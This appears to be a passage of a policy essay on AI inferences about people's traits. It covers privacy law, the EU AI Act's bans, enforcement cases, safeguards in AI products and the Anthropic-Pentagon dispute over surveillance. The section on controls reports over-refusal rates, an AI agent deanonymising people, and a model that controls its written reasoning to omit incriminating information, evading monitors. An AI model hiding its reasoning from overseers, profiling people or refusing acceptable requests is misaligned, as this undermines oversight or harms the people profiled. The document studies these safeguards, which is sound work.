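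In Colorado and Washington, the rules depend mainly on whether the company has drawn the inference. This resolves much of the dilemma, because the shop can keep ordinary receipts without special permission but cannot freely turn them into a pregnancy score. The general score is harder to regulate, because a model can use purchase patterns associated with pregnancy without anyone at the shop labeling them as such.

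This test also gives no extra protection to the receipts themselves. A thief who steals them can draw the inference that the shop never drew. Limits on how long the shop keeps its records therefore still matter, even where the law regulates inferences well.

A test based on intention is easier for an honest company to apply. California uses one for its right to limit the use of sensitive data, which applies only if a business processes the data to infer characteristics about the consumer. But regulators would often have to prove intention from a company's internal documents, and a company that never checked what its general score measured would have no such documents. The CJEU avoided this problem by making the company's intention irrelevant.

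A test based on likelihood produces odd results, although it seems more objective. If the law protected inferences that were more likely than not to be right, the customer's records in the earlier example of five monthly cues would become sensitive with the fourth purchase. The shop would have to calculate that probability to find out whether the rule applied, even though the rule was meant to prevent the calculation. An employer could also reject applicants based on an inference too weak to meet the threshold.

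A workable rule would probably protect every sensitive inference a company draws, even if inaccurate, and any score that closely tracks a protected trait, whatever the company calls it. Data that could reveal a trait would need only lighter protections, such as security requirements and time limits. Regulators would still need to find out what a score tracks, usually by testing it on people whose traits they already know.

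Solove would go further and base protection on harm and risk instead of the type of data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership similarly wants laws to focus on "sensitive uses", though partly so that developers can use more sensitive data in training. Both proposals depend on foreseeing what someone will do with the data, which is hard when the same pregnancy score could be used to send coupons or to make hiring decisions.

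### Making companies justify an inference

Protecting an inference as personal data doesn't ensure that it is reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that the GDPR gives people some control over how companies collect and process their data, but very little over how they evaluate it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people's rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker than for other personal data.

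They trace this to earlier CJEU decisions. In one, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The court ruled in 2014 that the facts about an applicant were personal data but the analysis of those facts was not. In 2017 it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. But the candidate could not use data protection law to correct the answers or challenge the mark.

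Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades a person's privacy or damages their reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, as a prediction or an opinion is, and someone uses it for an important decision. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
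2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

A person could afterwards challenge an inference as unreasonable. A job applicant, for example, might argue that grocery purchases are no basis for judging applicants, that pregnancy should not affect hiring decisions, or that the employer's model is usually wrong.

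The third of these requirements will exclude fewer inferences as models improve, because companies will find it easier to show that an inference is reliable. The first two do not depend on accuracy, so better models would not weaken them. For example, an employer with a model that predicted pregnancy perfectly would still have no good reason to use it in hiring.

The reliability requirement would also need to specify exactly how reliability is measured. In the earlier example of a rare trait, a company free to choose its own statistic would report that its model was right 90% of the time and omit that more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

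Proving reliability can also require more data. To show that its pregnancy score is accurate, a shop has to find out which customers are pregnant, which is the information it was supposed to do without. It could test the model on a small group of volunteers, but they may differ from other customers, as Target's registry users probably did.

Companies would also object to the cost. A bank with a few credit models could document each one, but a language model can draw thousands of different inferences in response to users' questions, and its developer cannot justify each inference in advance. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences would reduce the work, but someone would first have to decide which inferences were high-risk.

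Trade secrets are another obstacle. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the new right would have to be weighed against intellectual property, free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and note that EU trade secrets law gives models and their outputs extensive protection. Courts and regulators have since found partial solutions. Bonta's opinion distinguishes an inference from the algorithm that produced it, so a business may be able to disclose the inference while keeping the algorithm secret. In a 2025 case about automated credit checks, the CJEU ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

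No major privacy law has adopted the whole proposal, but a few contain parts of it. Germany's data protection act restricts how companies can use scores that predict a person's behaviour when deciding on contracts with that person. The company must be able to show that the data is essential to the calculation under a scientifically recognised statistical method, and it cannot base the score on addresses alone. These rules come close to Wachter and Mittelstadt's third requirement and include a little of the first. However, the CJEU said in 2023 that it had serious doubts about whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

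California's regulations on risk assessments, in force since January 2026, also regulate inferences only partly. A business must weigh the benefits and risks before it uses automated processing to infer certain traits, including intelligence, health and reliability, from systematic observation of workers, students or job applicants. The rule also covers inferences from someone's presence at a sensitive location. But businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing they had already begun when the regulations took effect, and the people they make inferences about get no general right to see the assessment or contest the inference.

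### Inferences that the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans some inferences outright, even if the person consents or the model is accurate. Three of the bans, which have applied since February 2025, concern inferences about individuals.

| What the Act forbids | Main exceptions | Similar inferences outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as faces and voices | Medical or safety reasons | A call centre inferring customers' moods from their voices |
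| Categorising individuals from biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some police work | Estimating age or health from a face |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime | Predicting which areas will have more crime |

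The ban on emotion recognition responds partly to doubts about whether such systems measure emotions at all, and partly to the unequal position of workers and students, who can rarely refuse. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly. An employer may use a system to detect that a driver is falling asleep, since tiredness is a physical state and not an emotion, but may not monitor stress throughout an office on general health grounds.

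Under the same guidelines, however, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. An employer may not analyse workers' faces in a video meeting to find out who is unhappy, but the ban does not stop it from running their emails through a language model for the same purpose. The GDPR and employment law may still forbid this, but the AI Act alone does not prevent employers from substituting text for video, and language models make text a better substitute than it was when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

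The ban on biometric categorisation has the same gap. A company may not infer somebody's religion from their face, but the ban does not cover inferring it from YouTube searches, as a language model did in the chat-log study. It also does not cover Target's pregnancy score, because the score used purchases and health is not one of the traits the ban lists. Even the insurer in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, whose model infers depression from callers' voices, would probably avoid both bans, because the callers are not at work and depression is a health condition.

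The ban on predicting crime is broader in one respect, because it covers profiling from any kind of data. The Act's preamble gives examples such as a person's nationality, number of children, debts and type of car. The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a police force could add other evidence to the profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. However, the exception requires that evidence to be objective, verifiable and directly linked to a crime.

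A ban on inferring a trait from any data would be harder to avoid, but it would also forbid more harmless or useful inferences. For example, teachers infer students' moods from their writing, and a charity may want to estimate the ethnic origins of the people it serves to see which groups it isn't reaching. The EU's bans on biometric inferences avoided many of these conflicts by covering only certain data or settings, but they leave a company free to infer the same trait from other data or in other settings.

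### Enforcement so far

In October 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Easylife, a catalogue retailer, £1.35 million for inferring customers' medical conditions from their purchases without their consent. Easylife had treated 80 of the products in its health catalogue as signs of particular conditions. If a customer bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, for instance, the company might infer arthritis and phone to sell them joint patches. It had profiled 145,400 people in this way. The regulator later agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000.

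Easylife's method was simpler than Target's, since a single product could trigger the inference. The inference was also easier to prove, because the company had deliberately matched products to conditions. A regulator would have more trouble proving an inference by a general marketing model that had only learned to recommend joint patches to people who bought jar openers.

Other cases have concerned companies that shared data revealing a trait. Norway fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021, partly because it told advertisers that particular people used the app, which disclosed information about their sexual orientation. A Norwegian court upheld the fine in 2024. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general. It had told advertisers the titles of articles people read, including titles that suggested the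 reader had a particular diagnosis.

The *Lindenapotheke* ruling may lead to more cases because it allows EU countries to let a company's competitors sue over GDPR breaches. A rival pharmacy can recognise a questionable practice and has a commercial reason to stop it. Customers often lack the knowledge and the motive to sue, because they do not know that anyone has inferred anything about them.

Enforcement of the AI Act's bans is at a much earlier stage. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Many governments missed the deadline for appointing those authorities, and no authority appears to have announced a fine under any of the three bans by December 2026. The best-known European penalty for inferring emotions came under the GDPR in 2022, when Hungary's regulator fined a bank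 250 million forints (more than €600,000) for using software to analyse recorded customer calls for emotions. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions would not cover that use, because those customers were neither at work nor in education.

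## Controls built into models and AI products

A law against an inference can usually be enforced only after somebody discovers the inference. A company that runs an AI model can act sooner, while the model is making the inference or before anyone uses it.

A user might paste 200 posts from an anonymous forum account into a chatbot and ask for the writer's religion, home town and name. The company that runs the chatbot could have several controls against this.

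| Control | What it examines | What it can block | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The current conversation | Open requests to profile or name somebody | Refusals of acceptable requests |
| Output check | The answer, before the user sees it | A stated name, address or trait | Wrongly blocked answers |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations from one account | Profiling in bulk | Less privacy for every customer |
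| Memory limit | What the assistant stores | Combining clues from separate conversations | Having to repeat themselves |
| Asking the user | An inference about that user | Keeping or sharing it without approval | Time and attention |

### Training a model to refuse

A developer first decides what the model should refuse to do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, for example, forbid customers to classify people by their behaviour or personal traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. The developer then collects requests the model should refuse and similar ones it should answer, trains the model to respond correctly to both, and tests it on new requests. Without the acceptable examples, the model would learn to refuse requests it should answer.

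OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released in 2024, to refuse to identify people by their voices but still answer questions about famous quotations. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, reproduces OpenAI's example. If an unknown speaker says "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source, but if a celebrity says a random sentence, it should not name the celebrity. OpenAI reported that the model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% in an early version, and answered 83% of those it should have answered, up from 70%.

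Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, give broader figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports the share of harmful requests that the model did not help with (the harmless response rate) and the share of sensitive but acceptable requests that the model refused (the over-refusal rate).

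| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Other companies build products on Anthropic's models through its API, which Anthropic tested without any added instructions. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, the model also receives standing safety instructions. For Fable 5.1, these instructions cut harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47% and led the model to refuse about one acceptable request in 300. A company that builds a profiling tool through the API writes its own instructions, so it could leave out these safety instructions.

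These totals are weak evidence about profiling. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5 on the API mainly because of questions about illegal drugs, and the card gives no separate rate for single requests about tracking and surveillance. In longer test conversations, where another Claude model played a user with a harmful aim, Fable 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 also did worse in this area than Opus 5. By contrast, Sonnet 5, for which Anthropic had updated these tests in June, tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier than previous models had. More capable models have therefore not become steadily better at refusing to help with surveillance.

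OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests at least as safely as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category tested and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI built the tests from difficult real conversations, so the scores do not represent ordinary use. The comparison also combines many subjects, so it does not show how often Astra would infer a stranger's religion if asked.

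A model usually cannot tell why a user wants to know who wrote a set of posts. The same request might come from a stalker, a moderator checking whether a banned member has returned, or the writer finding out how exposed they are.

A request that helps identify someone may not mention identification. Lermen and colleagues built their system from steps such as summarising profiles and ranking possible matches, which recruiters and researchers also ask models to do. They suggest that refusals might help a little but are pessimistic about blocking deanonymisation. When their agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews, it gave no name for 22. These included both refusals and cases where it found no convincing match, which the researchers did not count separately. In the later test on anonymous reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, so it evidently did not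 refuse most of those requests.

### Checking answers before users see them

A provider can also run a second model, called a classifier, that scores each request or answer for forbidden content and stops the conversation if the score is too high. OpenAI says it checks certain GPT-5.6 conversations this way and blocks unsafe output in real time.

The best-documented classifiers screen for other dangers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic checked every prompt to that model for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. An older model answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while API customers got a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names cybersecurity and biology as the areas where Fable has strong safeguards. Classifiers for those subjects would probably let through the request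 about the forum account.

A provider could train a classifier to detect personal inferences. It would easily detect an answer saying that the writer is probably Catholic and lives in Leeds, but a biography of a public figure might contain a very similar sentence. To tell them apart, the classifier would need context showing who the answer describes and where the information came from.

An output check also misses any inference that the answer does not state. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a work dinner and mentions that she feels sick in the mornings and has given up coffee. The assistant may infer that she is pregnant and suggest restaurants with good alcohol-free menus. A classifier would find only a list of restaurants. An insurer's assistant could also steer her towards a more expensive policy without stating the inference.

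A provider could look for inferences like these by examining the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or by using probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic lists real-time probes among its safeguards but doesn't say they look for inferences about people. Written reasoning has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those tests looked for misbehaviour such as sabotage, but a model could leave out an inference about a user just as easily.

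### Monitoring accounts for bulk profiling

An account that sends 10,000 requests in a week to summarise people's posts may belong to a profiling business, even if each request looks harmless on its own. To detect such accounts, a provider has to store conversations, score them with software and add up the scores for each account. Staff can then review the most suspicious accounts and restrict or close them.

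OpenAI says it has automated systems to find unsafe patterns across conversations, and that it trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic mentions offline monitoring and investigation. In these descriptions, neither company reports how often its systems catch people who profile others or how often they flag innocent customers.

Bulk profiling is presumably rare, so most flags would be false alarms, as with the rare trait in the earlier example. Suppose, using invented figures, that one account in 10,000 profiles people in bulk, and that monitoring catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Staff would have to read the conversations of about eleven innocent customers for every profiler they found. Recruiters and academics who summarise thousands of documents would be especially likely to be flagged.

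Monitoring also works against data minimisation, because the provider has to keep the conversations it wants to examine. Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Keeping these records lets Anthropic investigate misuse, but a model could also infer things about customers from them. Some safeguards start by inferring something about the user. For example, OpenAI applies stricter rules to people it knows or predicts to be under 18.

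### Limiting what an assistant remembers

An assistant with a memory stores selected facts from a conversation and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these stored facts from the inferences a model can draw from them. If a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the assistant might remember the request. It could also infer something about her health, her role at work and her relationship with her manager.

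A provider can limit memory by offering temporary chats that store nothing, by deleting facts after a set time, or by keeping work and family matters apart. These limits help in the same way as stopping a shop from linking a customer's purchases. But users then have to repeat themselves, and the assistant can't make useful connections between conversations.

Major chatbots let users read and delete stored memories. But deleting the memory of a sick-leave email may not delete a conclusion that the assistant drew from it and stored separately. If the original chat remains available, the assistant could also draw that conclusion again.

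*Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a stricter control for assistants that serve more than one audience. Software checks who will receive the answer before it gives the model any stored information. The model cannot quote stored information it was not given, but it might still infer the same facts from something else in the conversation.

### Tests of what assistants share

The alternative is to give the model all the data and rely on it to share only what suits the situation. Researchers test this using contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its setting.

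In 2025, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues created CIMemories, a benchmark that gives models more than 100 facts about each invented user, and tasks for which some of those facts are necessary and others inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have kept back. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% over a single task, but this rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. An assistant that is careful with one email could therefore still reveal a lot over a year. Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. Newer models may do better.

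A model can also share information that it correctly identifies as inappropriate to share. According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), early benchmarks used written scenarios to test whether models could judge what was appropriate, while later work has studied the gap between those judgements and what agents do.

The results of these benchmarks also depend on what counts as a leak. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web agents, counts any use of the sensitive data in its tasks as a leak, whoever receives it. Telling a pharmacist about an allergy would therefore count as a leak, just as telling an advertiser would.

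Most of these tests give the assistant a secret and check whether it reveals it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) comes closer to testing inference, because it uses secrets that nobody stated and that emerge only when an agent combines information from several sessions. *CI-Work* (2026) applies contextual integrity to business agents, which may have access to the records of many people who never chose to use them.

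A second model can also check what the assistant shares. *PrivacyFlow* describes a 2024 design in which a supervising model considers each field in a form, including what the information is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. It passes only approved information to the model that fills in the form, and can leave a decision to the user. This takes extra computing, and the user has to answer some questions, but the model filling in the form cannot reveal facts it was never given.

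### Asking before an inference is kept or shared

Monteiro and colleagues studied which inferences people would accept if they could see them. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, most of whom used language models every day. Each participant uploaded their chat history to a tool that extracted facts, drew inferences from them and linked every inference to the messages it was based on.

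The inferences fell into six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals. Participants chose one inference from each category, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. One participant was missing an inference, so the group rated 215 in total.

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were generally more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended heavily on whether an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

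| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Participants considered 166 inferences accurate but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of them. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, did not think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. Other inferences were wrong because the tool misinterpreted why someone had typed something. It treated details in a pasted job advert as facts about the applicant, and a brainstorming session for a course as evidence of an interest in acting.

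Participants also cared who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns were fairly comfortable with the AI company (3.56). Overall, participants were least willing to share inferences about relationships and most willing to share those about interests.

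Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting data cannot fully control what a system infers from the rest, and propose a checkpoint after the system has made an inference:

1. When the system draws an inference, it shows the user the conclusion and the messages behind it, and the user accepts or rejects it.
2. If the system keeps the inference, the user can correct it, restrict its use or let it expire.
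3. Before anyone outside the company receives the inference, the user approves that recipient and purpose.

This would stop a company from turning a passing remark into a permanent label without the user's knowledge. It would also improve the assistant, since many of the inferences that bothered people were wrong or useless. But an assistant that drew ten inferences a day would ask the user for more than 3,600 decisions a year, and most people would probably start approving them without reading them. Monteiro and colleagues recognise this problem and leave open how often a system should ask.

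The results come from a small group who knew AI well and were willing to let researchers' software analyse their chats. People with more to hide may have chosen not to take part. The tool also shows what a system could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT stores or uses.

The checkpoint protects only the person using the assistant. If a user asks a chatbot to profile an ex-partner or the writer of an anonymous forum account, the chatbot would ask the user for permission rather than the person being profiled. The checkpoint also relies on the AI company to report its own inferences honestly, and the company may have a reason to use them for advertising. OpenAI, for example, has introduced adverts based on what people discuss with ChatGPT.

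### Downloaded models and hosted services

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can train such a model to refuse certain requests before releasing it, but cannot read the logs, close accounts or recall copies afterwards. Output checks, account monitoring and memory limits run on the computers that host the model, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Determined users can sometimes get round refusals on hosted models too, but the provider has a chance to notice and respond.

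Open models are already good enough for much of this work. Llama models drew conclusions about health and religion from volunteers' phone data, and one inferred people's country and gender from chat histories. Open models may be less useful for identifying who wrote anonymous texts. In the test on reviews, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far worse than Fable 5.2. Controls on hosted models could therefore prevent more identification than trait inference, at least until open models catch up. But one open model is weak evidence about the rest, especially since "Flash" usually denotes a smaller, cheaper version.

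The best argument for controls on hosted models is that most people use a few large services. OpenAI alone reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. A jealous partner or a nosy manager will probably use the chatbot already on their phone, and a refusal may make them give up. If they do harm somebody, the provider's logs could help investigators establish what happened. A provider can also improve its safeguards for all its users at once, whereas people who have downloaded a model may keep using the old version for years.

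Large organisations have more ways to avoid these controls. An AI provider can restrict their use of its models by contract, but such limits can be contentious, as Anthropic's dispute with the US government over surveillance showed. A data broker that already holds millions of profiles can run an open model on its own servers without any AI company's permission.

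## Government purchases of personal data in the United States

Data brokers also sell to the police, border agencies and intelligence services. An American agency generally needs a warrant to force a phone company to hand over records of a customer's past movements, which means showing a judge evidence of a link to a crime. It can often buy similar records from a broker without going to a judge.

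In 2026 this practice became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They disagreed about whether an AI company should restrict what the government does with data it can lawfully obtain.

### What agencies buy

Many phone apps record where their users are, often to sell adverts. The app's maker or an advertising company passes the records to a broker, which combines data from many apps and sells it. The records usually identify a phone by a code instead of its owner's name, but the addresses where the phone is kept at night and during working hours give a good idea of who owns it. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people in a set of 1.5 million phone users.

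The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it bought phone location data from the United States and abroad, and did not think it needed a warrant. In a letter that Wyden published three years later, the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. These records show which computers connected to each other but not what they sent, though they can still reveal that somebody visited an addiction clinic's website. Agencies can also infer relationships from location data, since two phones that spend every night in the same place probably belong to people who live together.

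Purchases are most useful to investigators who do not yet have a suspect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that US officials had used commercial location data to detect phones moving through a smuggling tunnel that ran under the Mexican border to a closed fast-food restaurant in Arizona. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence concluded in 2022 that commercially available data clearly had intelligence value. Supporters of the purchases also point out that a ban on American agencies alone would still let companies and foreign governments buy the same records.

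The same panel also made one of the best arguments against the practice, which is that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but smartphones had much the same effect. A purchase covers everybody in the dataset, most of whom have done nothing suspicious, and the agency doesn't have to tell them. Brokers' records are often wrong, and a security agency's mistake can do much more harm than a misdirected advert.

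### When harmless records add up

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. For decades, courts held that it did not protect records people had given to a business, such as bank statements or the phone numbers they dialled. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

The mosaic theory holds that collecting many harmless records can amount to a search because together they reveal a person's life. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied this reasoning to a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Anyone could have watched a single journey, but four weeks of journeys could show whether the driver went to church, drank heavily or was having an affair. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car.

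The Supreme Court came closer to the mosaic theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used, a total of 12,898 locations. The court ruled that this was a search, because such records give "an intimate window into a person's life". It said that obtaining seven days of records would also be a search, but did not rule on shorter periods. Any court that applies the mosaic theory has to decide how many records together need protection when no single record does.

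The U.S. Supreme Court removed the difficulty for phone locations in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which covers every phone in an area, to get data from Google. Google first gave them anonymised locations for phones within 150 metres of the robbery during the hour around it. The police narrowed the list, obtained two hours of data for the remaining phones, and then got the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

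The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that Chatrie had let Google collect the data. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026. Google recorded a location about every two minutes, so the ruling protects even about 60 readings. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–3 and that police can still obtain location histories, but will normally need a valid warrant.

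*Chatrie* protects location data however little of it the police obtain. Judges can apply this rule more easily than the mosaic theory, but it protects less against AI, because a model can build much the same picture from purchases, posts and other records that do not contain locations. *Chatrie* also weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by letting a company collect their data. But the police in that case had used a warrant to demand the data from Google, so the ruling could not settle whether buying data is a search. An agency can still argue that buying what any customer could buy is not a search.

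### The dispute over "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

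In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the term "any lawful use" in all his department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions on their use.

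Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. This is essentially the mosaic theory applied to purchased data. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic had also warned the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

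The Department answered that the government should decide how to use its tools within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic and the company could change its restrictions at any time. However, a contract that allows every lawful use has the same gaps as the law. If an agency may lawfully buy and combine records about millions of people, the contract allows it to do both with AI.

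On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

### OpenAI's terms

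OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department on 28 February. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that the agreement allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. The agreement also referred to existing laws and Department policies, but one critic told Fortune that the published terms would not stop the Department from changing those policies.

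OpenAI and the Department of War added stronger wording to their agreement on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the new terms rule out domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. Intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. On paper, OpenAI had therefore restricted the practice Amodei had described.

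The wording leaves some room for interpretation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance, and the Department understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Tech Policy Press asks what those words mean for Americans whose records are in a large dataset. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has the same concern.

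Suppose an agency buys the locations of every phone that has been near a foreign embassy in Washington and asks a model to find likely spies. The model would have to examine the movements of thousands of Americans who live or work nearby, and might infer who they are and whom they met. The agency could say it had not deliberately monitored any of them.

OpenAI staff rejected such readings. In Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, says the Pentagon had not asked for help analysing bulk data from brokers and that the agreement did not permit it. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for such analysis. Her claim is hard to reconcile with what the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden's office in 2021.

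### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within weeks and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August, the Department no longer relied on that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Department had deployed it.

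In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for it.

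Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended mainly on whether the Department could trust the company.

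On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling applies nationwide because only that court can review such designations. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

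### What each control would have stopped

The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, and they will not decide whether the government may use AI to combine purchased records about Americans. Legislators, agencies and AI companies can each restrict that use at a different point.

| Control | What it would stop | Who could enforce it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on purchases (input-side) | Buying new records without a court order | Courts | Congress changes the law |
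| Limit on searching and combining (use-side) | Profiling Americans from data the agency already holds | The agency's own lawyers and inspectors, or courts if it is a law | The agency changes its policy, or Congress the law |
| Supplier's terms (model-side) | Using that supplier's model for surveillance | The supplier, if it finds out | The agency changes supplier or negotiates new terms |

The best-known proposal to limit purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records from brokers if they would need a court order to demand those records. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Montana passed a similar state law in 2025. In July 2026, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) still warned that the Pentagon could use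 commercial language models against Americans.

Such a law would have kept agencies from getting many of the records Amodei described, and no model could have replaced all the information in them. But it would not remove data agencies had already bought or stop them from reading public posts, which can be enough for an AI agent to compile a dossier. Exceptions can also weaken such restrictions. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission restricted sales of sensitive location data by Venntel, a broker that had supplied federal agencies, but its order exempted some national security uses.

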